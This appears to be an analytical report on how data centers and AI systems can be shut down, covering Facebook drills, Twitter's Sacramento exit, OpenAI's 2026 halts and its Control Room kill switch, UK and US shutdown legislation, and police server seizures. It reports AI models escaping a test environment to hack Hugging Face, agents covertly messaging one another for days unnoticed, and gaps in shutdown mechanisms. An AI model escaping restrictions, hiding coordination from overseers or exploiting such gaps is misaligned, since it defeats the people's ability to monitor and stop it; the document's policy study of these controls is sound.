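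Both kinds of drill assume some warning. In 2018, Facebook had about a week's notice before Hurricane Florence reached North Carolina, where the company had a data center. Meta (2026) writes that its established methods work well with a few hours' notice or more, and introduces a new test, the Instantaneous PowerLoss Storm, for a power loss with no notice. @Scale's *Fast Solutions, Lasting Impact* (2025) describes an earlier incident in which an excavator damaged a power pole and forced Meta to cut the power to one of its data centers. Meta had accepted less reliable sites so that it could build faster to meet demand for AI.

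Other companies run similar tests. Dropbox, the file storage company, first successfully switched from its San Jose site to another city in 2015, according to its article *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness*. It had intended the switch as a one-off exercise.

### Twitter leaves Sacramento, December 2022

Twitter, now X, had three main data centers, in Sacramento, Portland and Atlanta. On September 5, 2022, extreme heat knocked out the Sacramento site. The other two kept the service running, but an executive warned that some users would lose access if another site failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter’s data center knocked out by extreme heat in California* (2022). Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, had complained in a whistleblower report that the company had too little redundancy and no plan for a cold restart. Techdirt's *It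 Took Just Four Days* quotes his view that even a minor overlapping failure could threaten Twitter's survival.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and began cutting its costs, which included $100 million a year for its Sacramento data center. The building belonged to NTT, a Japanese telecommunications company, and housed servers for many other customers. Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story* reprints extracts from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk describing what followed. A manager told Musk that Twitter could not leave safely in less than six to nine months. Sacramento was still serving traffic, and the rooms in Portland needed upgrades before they could take its racks. Musk gave the staff 90 days to move out.

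Shortly before Christmas, on a flight to Texas, a cousin of Musk's suggested that they move the servers themselves, and Musk had the plane turn back to Sacramento. An employee on night duty showed the group the Twitter room, which held about 5,200 racks of 30 computers each. The employee said contractors would have to lift the floor panels and disconnect the cables. Musk opened a panel with a pocketknife, crawled under the floor and unplugged one rack to see what would happen.

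Nothing visibly failed, and the removal began. Musk's team rolled the racks out without crates or padding. When four racks were on the truck, NTT's executives ordered the team to stop and wanted it to use specialist movers. Musk's cousin found a company that charged a tenth of the price. The racks still held users' data, which Twitter was supposed to wipe before moving the machines. The team learned this only after the machines had left the room, and the wiping software wasn't working. The team padlocked and tracked the trucks, and all of them reached Portland.

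A New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald describes employees who worried about losing the servers while the company put savings first. Unlike an orderly shutdown, the move went ahead without a proper search for what depended on Sacramento, a tested drain, data wiping or preparation of the new site. The most obvious dangers, transport damage and a data leak, do not seem to have happened, and the harm came from dependencies that nobody had found.

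Twitter stayed online on December 24, the day it closed its Sacramento data center, but several internal systems failed, including one for dealing with illegal and harmful content. Data Center Dynamics reported that staff came in over the holiday to repair them. On December 28, Twitter had a seven-hour outage. Techdirt blames the server move and reads Isaacson as doing the same, but Musk was also changing the software behind the service that day, so the move may not have been the only cause. The servers remained unstable for two months, according to Isaacson's account in Asia Business Daily. The newspaper adds that many of them had never left Sacramento.

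In March 2023 Musk called the shutdown a mistake and said nobody had told him that Twitter's software contained 70,000 hard-coded references to Sacramento. These references are fixed addresses in the code, so programs kept trying to reach machines that were no longer there. A month later he told the BBC that the result had been "quite catastrophic" and that the company had "really rushed to put it back" (Fortune, 2023).

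Twitter coped with losing Sacramento in September but struggled in December. This is probably in part because the September heat shut the site down only temporarily, so faults in rarely used systems could wait until the machines came back. Twitter had also laid off thousands of people in between, including infrastructure staff who would have known where the references to Sacramento were. A drill like Facebook's would have exposed many of those references while Sacramento was still available as a backup.

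Isaacson judges the episode more favorably than Techdirt does. In his account, Twitter survived and its staff learned that Musk was serious about urgency. Musk's team also showed that a few people with the tenant's authority can start taking a large installation apart overnight. But the same people owned the service and could choose to accept two months of trouble. An outsider who unplugged the same servers would also have faced Twitter's engineers, who could restore service from the other two sites.

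### OpenAI's halts in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI responded by immediately pausing inference (running a trained model to produce output) by its most advanced models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

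On August 18, OpenAI announced a broader halt. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the company's latest models intended for release. Afterwards, its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI acted partly because of preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be able to carry out exceptionally dangerous cyberattacks. Many Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that the work would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements.

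The company also expects its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A dangerous job could therefore run for about an hour after detection even if everyone met these deadlines.

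A shutdown the following month took longer. In September, a research model in training found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert, which a human reviewer acknowledged, but the run did not stop automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", in OpenAI's words. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

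OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, and some reached the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that the company fixed these problems and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

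In November the company introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop the output of any research job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it from Control Room. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that the work is safe.
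2. Each time the job wants output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a researcher or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses all its later requests.

A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds. The engines handle so many requests that they briefly store Control Room's responses instead of checking with it each time. A stopped job can therefore keep running until the stored response expires. OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay.

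The design avoids a repeat of September's failure, when the run did not stop as expected. Research jobs are numerous and their code changes constantly, so OpenAI put the control in the inference engines, which have much less code and handle every request. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request, which would halt research across the company. OpenAI evidently prefers that to losing its ability to stop a model. Some lawmakers want to require a shutdown capability by law, but OpenAI built this one voluntarily.

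Control Room covers only research. OpenAI's systems for customers are more centralized and have their own means of taking a model down. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's own program may keep running after the stop, although it can get nothing more from the model. The 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives. Even a perfect switch would have saved little of the two and a half hours in the September run if the staff were still unsure whether to press it. The company has not published how often it has used the system or how many of the alerts behind its orders were false.

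### Stopping and restarting compared

The table sets the three companies' experiences side by side. The times are not strictly comparable, since each company stopped something different.

| Case | What stopped | Time to stop | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Control Room | Model output for one research job | Up to 35 seconds from the order | When staff allow the work to resume |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | About 2.5 hours for the run that caused the pause | 11 days |
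| Facebook, by 2018 | Web traffic at one data center | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Facebook, by 2018 | All traffic at one data center | 110 minutes | 2 hours |
| Twitter, December 2022 | Its servers in Sacramento | Begun overnight, against a safe estimate of 6 to 9 months | About 2 months of instability |

Stopping was faster than recovering in every case, but for different reasons. Empty caches and the need to restart services in the right order delayed Facebook's engineers, who could shorten that delay with practice. Twitter's engineers had to find and repair code that still expected the missing machines. OpenAI could have restarted its computers at any moment, but it spent the 11 days finding and fixing security flaws. An operator that halts its work because it distrusts a model has to settle that doubt before it restarts, and spare equipment will not speed that up.

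Halting a job leaves the building running and the model's weights on the drives, where another job with permission can load them. Because a halt disrupts so little, an operator can use one on suspicion alone, which nobody would do with a building's main power supply. The halt lasts only as long as the operator controls the software that grants permission. Someone who held the servers and could read the weights could run the model with different software that doesn't require Control Room's permission.

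## Critical infrastructure status and shutdown orders

OpenAI can stop its own research jobs in seconds because it controls them and is willing to stop them. To shut down a data center against its operator's wishes, a government would need the legal power to order the shutdown and somebody able to carry it out. In December 2026 the United Kingdom was in the last stages of passing its first minimum security rules for data centers. Ministers had refused to add an explicit power to shut one down, although another part of the bill may let them do something close to it.

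### The 2024 designation

On September 12, 2024, the UK government made data centers part of its critical national infrastructure, the assets whose loss would badly harm essential services, national security or the working of the state. Water, energy and emergency services already had that status. The designation gave operators a team of officials to watch for threats, access to the security agencies and a coordinated government response to incidents. It imposed no duties on operators and gave ministers no power to close a site. Operators still faced no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience in March 2026, according to the UK Government's *Data centres*.

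The UK government's case for protecting data centers rests on the harm an outage can cause. In July 2022, two data centers that served a single hospital trust failed in a heatwave. Most clinical IT systems went down at three hospitals, and the trust spent an unplanned £1.4 million on technology. The industry is also concentrated, with ten operators earning 80 percent of its UK revenue and controlling two thirds of its live capacity. Deliberately shutting down a shared data center risks the same kind of harm, because the building that houses a dangerous AI system may also house a hospital's records.

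### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add

UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), which the government introduced in November, extends the UK's 2018 cyber security rules for essential services to data centers. In its original text, the bill covers data centers with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt if they serve outside customers, or at least 10 megawatts if they serve only the company that owns or manages them. About ten of Nvidia's AI racks would draw a megawatt, so a hyperscale data center is well above both thresholds. A group of buildings can count as one data center. The bill exempts sites that the intelligence agencies run, and commercial services to the extent that they handle secret or top secret material for the government.

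The regulated company is the one that provides the building, power, cooling and security. Companies that sell cloud computing fall into a separate category under the Information Commission, the UK's data protection regulator. An AI developer that only rents servers may fall into neither category. An order sent to the operator of a shared site may therefore reach a company that has no control over the AI model in question.

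Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise data centers day to day. Operators would have three months to register after becoming subject to the rules. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), they would have to report a qualifying incident within 24 hours, send a fuller account within 72, and then tell the customers the incident had probably harmed. Data center operators would also have to report serious near misses.

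Ofcom could demand information, interview staff, and enter premises to examine the equipment. If it found a breach, it could order interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines while the breach lasted. The bill would also let ministers write further regulations, with fines of up to £17 million or 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Those regulations could allow inspectors to search premises and take away documents "or other things" relevant to their work. Ministers could require inspectors to get a warrant first but would not have to.

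An inspector who took away a server under such rules would be seizing it only as evidence. The operator would stay in charge of the site, and the inspector would be there to check that the operator was keeping it secure and running. Under clause 29 of the bill, anything that harms a system's availability counts as a "compromise", so a shutdown is the kind of event the rules are meant to prevent.

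### Whether a direction could require a shutdown

Part 4 of the bill goes further than inspection, as Clause 43 would let a Secretary of State, a senior minister, give a regulated company a direction in the interests of national security. In the committee debate on February 10, transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick proposed an explicit power to make companies remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities. He withdrew the amendment after the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already covered this. The clause's examples of what a minister may require include "removing, disabling or modifying goods or facilities", as well as changes to services.

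A data center is a facility in the ordinary sense of the word, and its servers are goods, so on a plain reading a minister could direct an operator to disable either. A minister could probably also order a company to end a service. The clause mentions only modifying services, which an operator's lawyer could argue excludes ending them, but it only gives examples of what a direction may contain. Narayan told the committee that ministers had left the list open on purpose so that they could respond to unforeseen threats.

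The harder obstacle is that the power can be used only if somebody has compromised the regulated company's network and information systems, or is threatening to, in a way that puts national security at risk. Narayan's example was an energy company that has to remove a hostile state's hackers from its network. Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative MP, asked about a wind farm fitted with parts that a foreign state could switch off remotely, and Narayan said he would broadly expect the power to cover that. In both cases the regulated company's own systems are at risk.

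The case is different if a customer's AI model attacks other people from a data center that is itself working normally. The operator could argue that nobody had compromised its systems. A minister might answer that a model able to break into other networks also threatens the one it runs on, which is plausible if the model has already escaped its restrictions. No court has had to decide the question.

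A direction must also be necessary and proportionate. Narayan said that a minister would probably have to consider the economic effect on the company and whether other means could achieve the same result. Engineers at a large data center can usually end one job or isolate one customer's servers instead. An order to stop the whole site would be easier to justify if nobody could tell which machines the dangerous system was using, or if the operator could not cut them off separately.

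Clause 43 probably allows a shutdown order when hackers have penetrated a data center and no lesser measure would work. It is doubtful that the clause allows one against a misbehaving AI model. In either case the minister's order goes to the company, whose staff would have to carry it out. Part 4 provides for inspections, notices of contravention and financial penalties if the company doesn't comply.

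Ministers could use the power with little publicity. Ben Spencer, who spoke for the Conservatives in the committee, pointed out that the Secretary of State could withhold the reasons for a direction and skip consultation on national security grounds. Spencer wanted ministers to report each use to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see secret material. Narayan answered that ministers would lay directions before Parliament unless doing so would harm national security. Spencer objected that Parliament would then not know that a secret direction existed.

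A direction also overrides a company's other legal duties, and Narayan said it could forbid a company to report a risk while fixing it. In a shutdown, customers would notice that their servers were down, but the operator might not be allowed to tell them why.

None of this was law at the start of December 2026. UK Parliament's official list of stages for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the Commons finished its initial consideration of the bill on June 16, and a Lords committee examined it on September 1 and 3. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' response on December 7. Even after the bill becomes law, the data center rules won't take effect until the government passes secondary legislation, and Ofcom and ministers still have to settle much of the detail with the industry.

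### Alex Sobel's amendment, clause by clause

Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to give ministers a clear shutdown power before the bill left the Commons. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems that they use or deploy. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent backed the proposal. The amendment did not require such regulations, so a later government could have declined to write them.

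A minister could have used the powers only in an "AI security or operational emergency", which required reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something had compromised a computer system on which an essential activity, such as health care or energy supply, relied.
- An AI system that a data center used or deployed had caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not it was acting on its own.
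- The compromise had a reasonable likelihood of contributing to a catastrophe, meaning large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, defense or intelligence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe that very great harm is possible. This is sensible in an emergency, when waiting for proof could mean acting too late, but it makes the minister depend heavily on technical advice. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. Officials who have never examined a model would have to judge an emergency largely from its effects or from what its developer told them.

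The definition of "used or deployed" limits the trigger to AI systems that somebody has made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model still in training or internal testing would normally fall outside it, however dangerous its behavior.

The amendment would also have required regulations making operators of data centers used for AI install whatever equipment they needed to comply, set up secure channels for the minister to reach them, and hold regular emergency exercises. It did not define the equipment, which might be software that ends a customer's jobs at one company and a way to cut power to particular halls at another. Facebook's early drills took more than ten hours and its later ones less than two, which supports requiring regular exercises.

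Any shutdown mechanism can become a target. In the June 16 debate, the chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee told MPs that hundreds of Chinese-made buses in Norway and Denmark had turned out to contain kill switches (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Sobel's design would avoid the worst of this problem if the minister's channel carried only an order and the operator's staff did the switching. An intruder could still send a false order, so the staff would need a reliable way to check it.

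After a shutdown, the data center would have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before it could resume. Recovery would depend on both the machinery and how quickly the company could satisfy the government. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 had a similar cause, although OpenAI itself decided when its security was good enough.

Failing to meet the requirements on equipment, channels, exercises or restarting would have been a criminal offense. The amendment's strongest provision would have allowed regulations that let the minister or a designated person act directly instead of ordering the operator to act. If the minister reasonably believed that somebody was committing such an offense, had committed one or might be about to, either could have closed premises, turned off systems or taken any other action necessary to control the risk.

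The offense covers breaches of the preparatory requirements, but the amendment does not explicitly make it an offense to refuse the shutdown order itself. An operator with the right equipment and a good record of exercises could therefore argue that its refusal did not trigger the power to step in. The regulations could presumably have closed this gap.

Parliament and the courts would have become involved only after the event. The minister had to lay a report before Parliament explaining the reasons for a shutdown direction within seven days of giving it, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Clause 43 has no such deadline, and it has an exception for national security that the shutdown power lacked. If officials closed a site or turned off systems themselves, they had to notify the company in writing as soon as reasonably practicable and tell it of its right to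 go to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation.

Nobody would have needed a judge's permission beforehand. This is easy to defend when a system is attacking hospitals or power stations, since even an hour's delay could do serious damage. But a mistaken shutdown could also do serious harm within an hour, and compensation afterwards would not help the patients of a hospital that had lost its records. The amendment allowed the minister to order a single AI system stopped while the rest of the building kept running, which would reduce that risk where the operator was able to do it.

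The remaining provisions would have made planning and licensing authorities take account of government guidance, and required a report every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies, including systems that escape human oversight. The House debated the amendment with many others, and the bill went to the Lords without it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that the third reading, the last Commons vote on a bill as a whole, passed without a division.

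### The Hugging Face breach and the Lords amendment

A month later, AI models under test at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* repeats a report that about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, found a way to communicate through a message board. They reportedly exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. Anthropic then checked its own agents and found comparable incidents.

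Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an amendment in early September that would have given the state a legal means to intervene if an AI model malfunctioned. He called it "a necessary emergency kill switch" and argued that the government lacked a clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown. Narayan, however, had told MPs in February that clause 43 would let ministers order companies to disable facilities once the bill became law.

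The government rejected the idea on September 11. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government said developers were responsible for making their products safe and the AI Security Institute would keep studying the risks. Officials also said they were considering more targeted measures for the most significant dangers.

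Closing every data center in Britain would leave most leading AI models running, because they come from American or Chinese companies that can serve British users from abroad. But Sobel's amendment addressed AI systems doing damage from a British data center, and the argument about foreign models does not cover that case. A shutdown power could still be worth having for those systems. Its value depends on how many dangerous systems run in Britain, which the government did not estimate.

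*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, agrees with the refusal for different reasons. It argues that a large organization runs thousands of models, agents and outside services, so stopping them all to deal with one bad agent would do more harm than the agent. The article also cites Anthropic's account of models that reached live systems during tests because of a misconfigured test environment. It concludes that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented such incidents, and that companies should instead know exactly which systems each agent can reach and be able to withdraw that access.

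This argument is persuasive about everyday failures inside a business, but weaker against an amendment that applied only to catastrophic risks and let the minister stop one AI system. It also matters little that a shutdown power does not prevent incidents, since its purpose is to end them.

The Hugging Face breach would probably not have met the "used or deployed" part of Sobel's trigger, because it began inside a test with models that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is also not an obvious example of an essential service. The main problem is that nobody can order a stop to something that nobody has noticed, and the agents had been communicating for days before OpenAI found out. OpenAI then halted the work itself, so a government power would have helped only if the company had refused or taken too long to decide.

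According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the UK government announced on October 12 that it would look at strengthening the bill against AI risks, and that the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. It followed this with an amendment on October 19, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to find out how AI security incidents occur and stop them from happening again.

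Critics disagree about how much power that amendment gives. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it gives very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that don't comply. Smith also argues that a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data center uses its model. Smith worries that this would slow British access to foreign models, and cites research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK, compared with the United States.

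Miller makes the opposite complaint in *Cyber security*. Miller works for HelmGuard, which monitors AI agents and so has an interest in stricter rules. Miller reads the clause as a power to gather information after an incident in which someone loses oversight or control of an agent, and points out that a company that never had oversight cannot lose it. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to reply in writing. Miller also says many people see the Hugging Face breach as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill.

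Both could be partly right, since a power to inspect and test can be broad and still apply only in narrow circumstances. Neither describes a power to switch anything off. The government has since moved some way toward its critics on the principle. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that on November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". Burnham wants other countries to agree to this during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. In Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*, Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who had backed Sobel's amendment, welcomed the plan and said that AI systems do not stop at national borders. An international agreement would meet the government's objection that a British switch could not reach models abroad, provided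 that the countries where those models run sign it.

### Ordering the developer instead

The Hugging Face breach also prompted a US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would let officials issue graduated orders to an AI developer. The developer would carry out the orders itself, and officials would get no access to its servers.

This places the order with the company that controls the model. Sobel's amendment placed its duties on the data center operator, which in a shared building may be able to do little more than cut power to a customer's racks. A developer can usually stop a model in every building where it runs without affecting other systems there. Because most of the leading developers are American, such an order could also stop copies in British data centers, while a British order to a British site would leave the American copies running.

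The American approach relies on the developer's cooperation. Officials without access to the developer's systems could not shut the model down themselves if the developer refused. If it said the model had stopped, they would have to trust its word or look for outside evidence. The developer also cannot stop copies it does not control, such as stolen copies or versions it has published for download.

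The table compares the British and American powers by who would carry out a stop and what officials could do in the building.

| Power | Who would stop the computing | What officials could do on site | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 designation | Nobody, since it contains no power to stop a site | Nothing new | In effect |
| Ofcom's supervision | Nobody, since its aim is to keep sites running | Enter, inspect and interview staff | In the bill, not yet law |
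| Clause 43 direction | The operator, if the power extends to a shutdown | Inspect | In the bill, not yet law |
| Sobel's amendment | The operator first, then officials if it broke the rules | Close the premises and turn off systems | Left out of the bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer | No access to the developer's servers | A bill in the US House of Representatives |

Only Sobel's amendment would have sent officials in to do the work, and it would have been the hardest of these powers to use well. A designated official who arrived to turn off systems would need the technicians on site and the engineers elsewhere, who would hardly need the official if they were willing to cooperate. Without their cooperation, the official could cut the power, but that would stop everything in the building without the safeguards of an orderly shutdown. Finding and ending one AI system without the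 engineers' help would be much harder.

The emergency exercises would therefore probably have mattered more than the right to close premises, because they would have shown officials in advance which staff could isolate a single system and how long it took. Police officers with a warrant already have the right to enter a data center, but they also arrive without knowing this.

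## Forced entry by police and by a militia

Police who only want to seize the machines don't need most of that knowledge. They have to find the right servers, switch them off and carry them out, without keeping anything running. German, American and Dutch investigators have all done this to hosting companies, sometimes harming customers who weren't suspects. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the army, had held the country's main telecom data centers for almost ten months when most Sudanese lost phone and internet service in February 2024. By most accounts, the RSF ordered the shutdown.

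### CyberBunker, September 2019

The West German military built a bunker at Traben-Trarbach, on the Mosel river, in the 1970s, and the armed forces' weather service worked there until 2012. The next owner turned it into a hosting business known as CyberBunker. DatacenterDynamics' *German court convicts eight over illegal bulletproof data center* lists Wall Street Market, then the world's second-largest online drug market, among CyberBunker's alleged customers. Investigators called the business a bulletproof host, meaning it rented out servers, barely checked who was renting them and ignored complaints and police requests.

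On September 26, 2019, more than 600 officers raided the 13-hectare site and shut it down. The military had designed the bunker for war, but it did not protect its occupants from the country's own police, who could prepare for as long as they needed, choose the day and bring far more people than any private guard force could resist.

A court in the nearby city of Trier tried eight people from October 2020 to December 2021 and convicted all of them of forming and belonging to a criminal organization. The main defendant, a Dutchman, received five years and nine months in prison, SecurityWeek reported. Six others received sentences ranging from two years and four months to four years and three months, and the eighth received a suspended sentence of one year. But the court acquitted them of being accessories to some 250,000 crimes that customers had allegedly committed through the site, according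 to Euronews' *German court convicts eight for operating illegal data centre in ex-military bunker* (2021). German law punishes helping with a crime only if the help is intentional, which is hard to prove against a landlord who deliberately avoids asking what customers are doing.

Prosecutors also opened 227 cases against customers. The police held the building and the machines, but prosecutors had to drop most of the cases because they had no lead on who the customers were, as a chief public prosecutor explained in *Darknet operators of cyber bunker convicted and sentenced in Germany*.

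CyberBunker was an easy target in one respect, because a single group of suspects ran the building, the servers and the business. The police could stop everything without first working out whose machine was whose, as they would have to in a colocation site.

### DigitalOne, June 2011

FBI agents raided a data center in Reston, Virginia, at 1:15 a.m. on June 21, 2011, as Kopytoff reported in *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline* (2011). DigitalOne, a Swiss hosting company, rented space there and rented servers to clients. The company said the agents were interested in only one client. Its chief executive said that the raid knocked at least 120 companies' websites offline and that they were still down 35 hours later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011).

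Some accounts of the raid overstate how much equipment the FBI took. DigitalOne at first told a client that the agents had taken three enclosures, in a message quoted in Daring Fireball's *FBI Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites* (2011), and some later accounts mention several racks. Within a week the company had lowered the figure to one enclosure of 16 blade servers, according to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011). Blade servers are thin machines that slide into a shared metal case that supplies their power and network connections. The lower figure also fits the FBI's count better. MuckRock's *Instapaper raid*, a public records request, links the raid to an international operation in which the FBI seized 22 servers in the United States and 25 abroad.

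Sixteen servers can easily host the websites of 120 small companies. DigitalOne's own website went down too, so the enclosure may also have held something the rest of its business relied on.

Two of the clients who lost a server described what happened. Pinboard, a bookmarking service, lost its main database server. According to Pinboard's *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011), the service was offline for several hours and ran with reduced features for about four days, although the FBI returned the server after about a day. Pinboard lost no bookmarks, because a second server held a full copy. Marco Arment, who ran the reading app Instapaper, at first believed that the FBI had nearly all of the app's data, but later learned that the agents had apparently taken the server without its hard drives. Arment called the seizure illegal and did not expect an explanation, the server's return or any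 compensation.

A US search warrant must describe the place agents will search and the things they will take. In an ordinary office, the equipment described usually belongs to one owner. In a colocation data center, the suspect's files may be on a hosting company's server, inside another company's building, in a case shared with fifteen other servers. Agents can copy the drives on site, remove one server or remove the whole case. If they don't know exactly which server they need, they have a reason to take more.

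DigitalOne had no employees at the building when the agents arrived that night, according to The Daily Beast's *FBI Seizes Web Servers* (2011), and the company could not check from Switzerland which clients' servers the agents had taken. The raid might have affected far fewer people if someone who knew the installation had been there to point out the right machine.

Taking hardware makes even less sense in a hyperscale data center. A cloud company usually spreads each customer's files in encrypted pieces over many drives and runs many customers' work on the same server. A seized server would contain fragments belonging to people unrelated to the case. Police who want a cloud customer's files therefore normally serve an order on the company and receive a copy. Physical seizure remains useful mainly against hosts that refuse such orders.

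### Dutch seizures in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent seizures have been in the Netherlands, which has a large hosting industry. On November 12, 2025, a Dutch cybercrime team took about 250 servers from data centers in The Hague and Zoetermeer, according to the Dutch police's *Thousands of servers seized in massive cybercrime investigation* (2025). These ran thousands of virtual servers, programs that behave like separate computers, which the host rented out individually. The host had come up in more than 80 investigations since 2022. TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting* identified the host as CrazyRDP and reported that police had made no arrests. Police took the machines to end the crimes at once and then search the data for the people behind them.

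In the next operation, on May 18, 2026, the Dutch financial crime agency seized more than 800 servers, over three times as many as in the previous one. It also searched two data centers and three businesses and arrested two men who ran hosting companies. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that investigators suspect the men of providing resources to organizations under EU sanctions and describe one of the companies as a front for a sanctioned web host. One of the men denies wrongdoing and says that closing a legitimate company will not stop cybercrime but will harm many innocent people. The host told its customers that the data on the servers was permanently lost. Any lawful customers without a copy elsewhere lost their data too.

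Dutch prosecutors can do less than this if a host cooperates. They normally begin by asking the host to remove illegal material, and in some cases they can then order the removal with a judge's authorization. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), a letter to parliament, explains that these steps are often not enough against bulletproof hosts. The minister also told parliament that criminal investigations of hosts take months or years, while most cases need immediate action.

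### Emptying an AI data center

Even 800 servers would be a small load compared with the contents of an AI data center. A site with 100,000 AI chips, at 72 chips a rack, has about 1,390 racks. If each rack weighs about 1.36 tonnes (3,000 pounds), together they weigh about 1,900 tonnes. A truck carrying 20 tonnes could take 14 racks, so the racks would fill about 100 trucks, not counting storage, network switches or pumps.

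A site like this is much smaller than the largest data centers. At 100 kilowatts a rack, its AI servers draw 139 megawatts. By Epoch AI's ratio, that implies a rated IT load of about 158 megawatts, an eighth of Colossus 2's.

Nvidia's racks normally have four chips to a server, so the site holds about 25,000 servers. That is some 30 times as many as Dutch investigators seized in May 2026 and 100 times as many as they seized in November 2025. The difference in weight is even greater. If an ordinary server weighs around 20 kilograms, the 800 seized in May 2026 weighed 16 tonnes and would fit on one truck.

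Removing the racks would also take a long time. The manager who told Elon Musk that Twitter could not safely leave Sacramento in less than six to nine months was talking about 5,200 racks, or roughly 130 to 200 a week. At that rate, 1,390 racks would take seven to ten weeks. Much of that estimate was for keeping Twitter online and preparing another site, so a government that cared about neither could go faster. But it would also have to drain and disconnect liquid cooling pipes, which Twitter's racks did not have.

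A state would be more likely to occupy a hyperscale data center than to remove its equipment, whatever it wanted from the site. To stop the computing, it could have the power cut and post guards at the doors. To get the model weights, it would need a few drives and someone able to decrypt them. To use the chips, it would need a building that could supply 100 kilowatts to each rack and remove the heat, and the chips are already in one. Epoch AI's cost model estimates that the land, buildings and plant of a 158-megawatt site cost about $1.9 billion, and a state that took the chips elsewhere would leave all of that behind.

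Two situations would change this calculation. An army that expected to lose the territory might take what it could, and a state barred by export controls from buying advanced chips might want them badly enough to build a new facility for them. Either would probably start by taking a few hundred racks.

A state that holds a site still has to decide whether to keep it running, but the RSF did not have to do so for almost ten months because the companies' own technicians kept working.

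### Khartoum, April 2023 to May 2024
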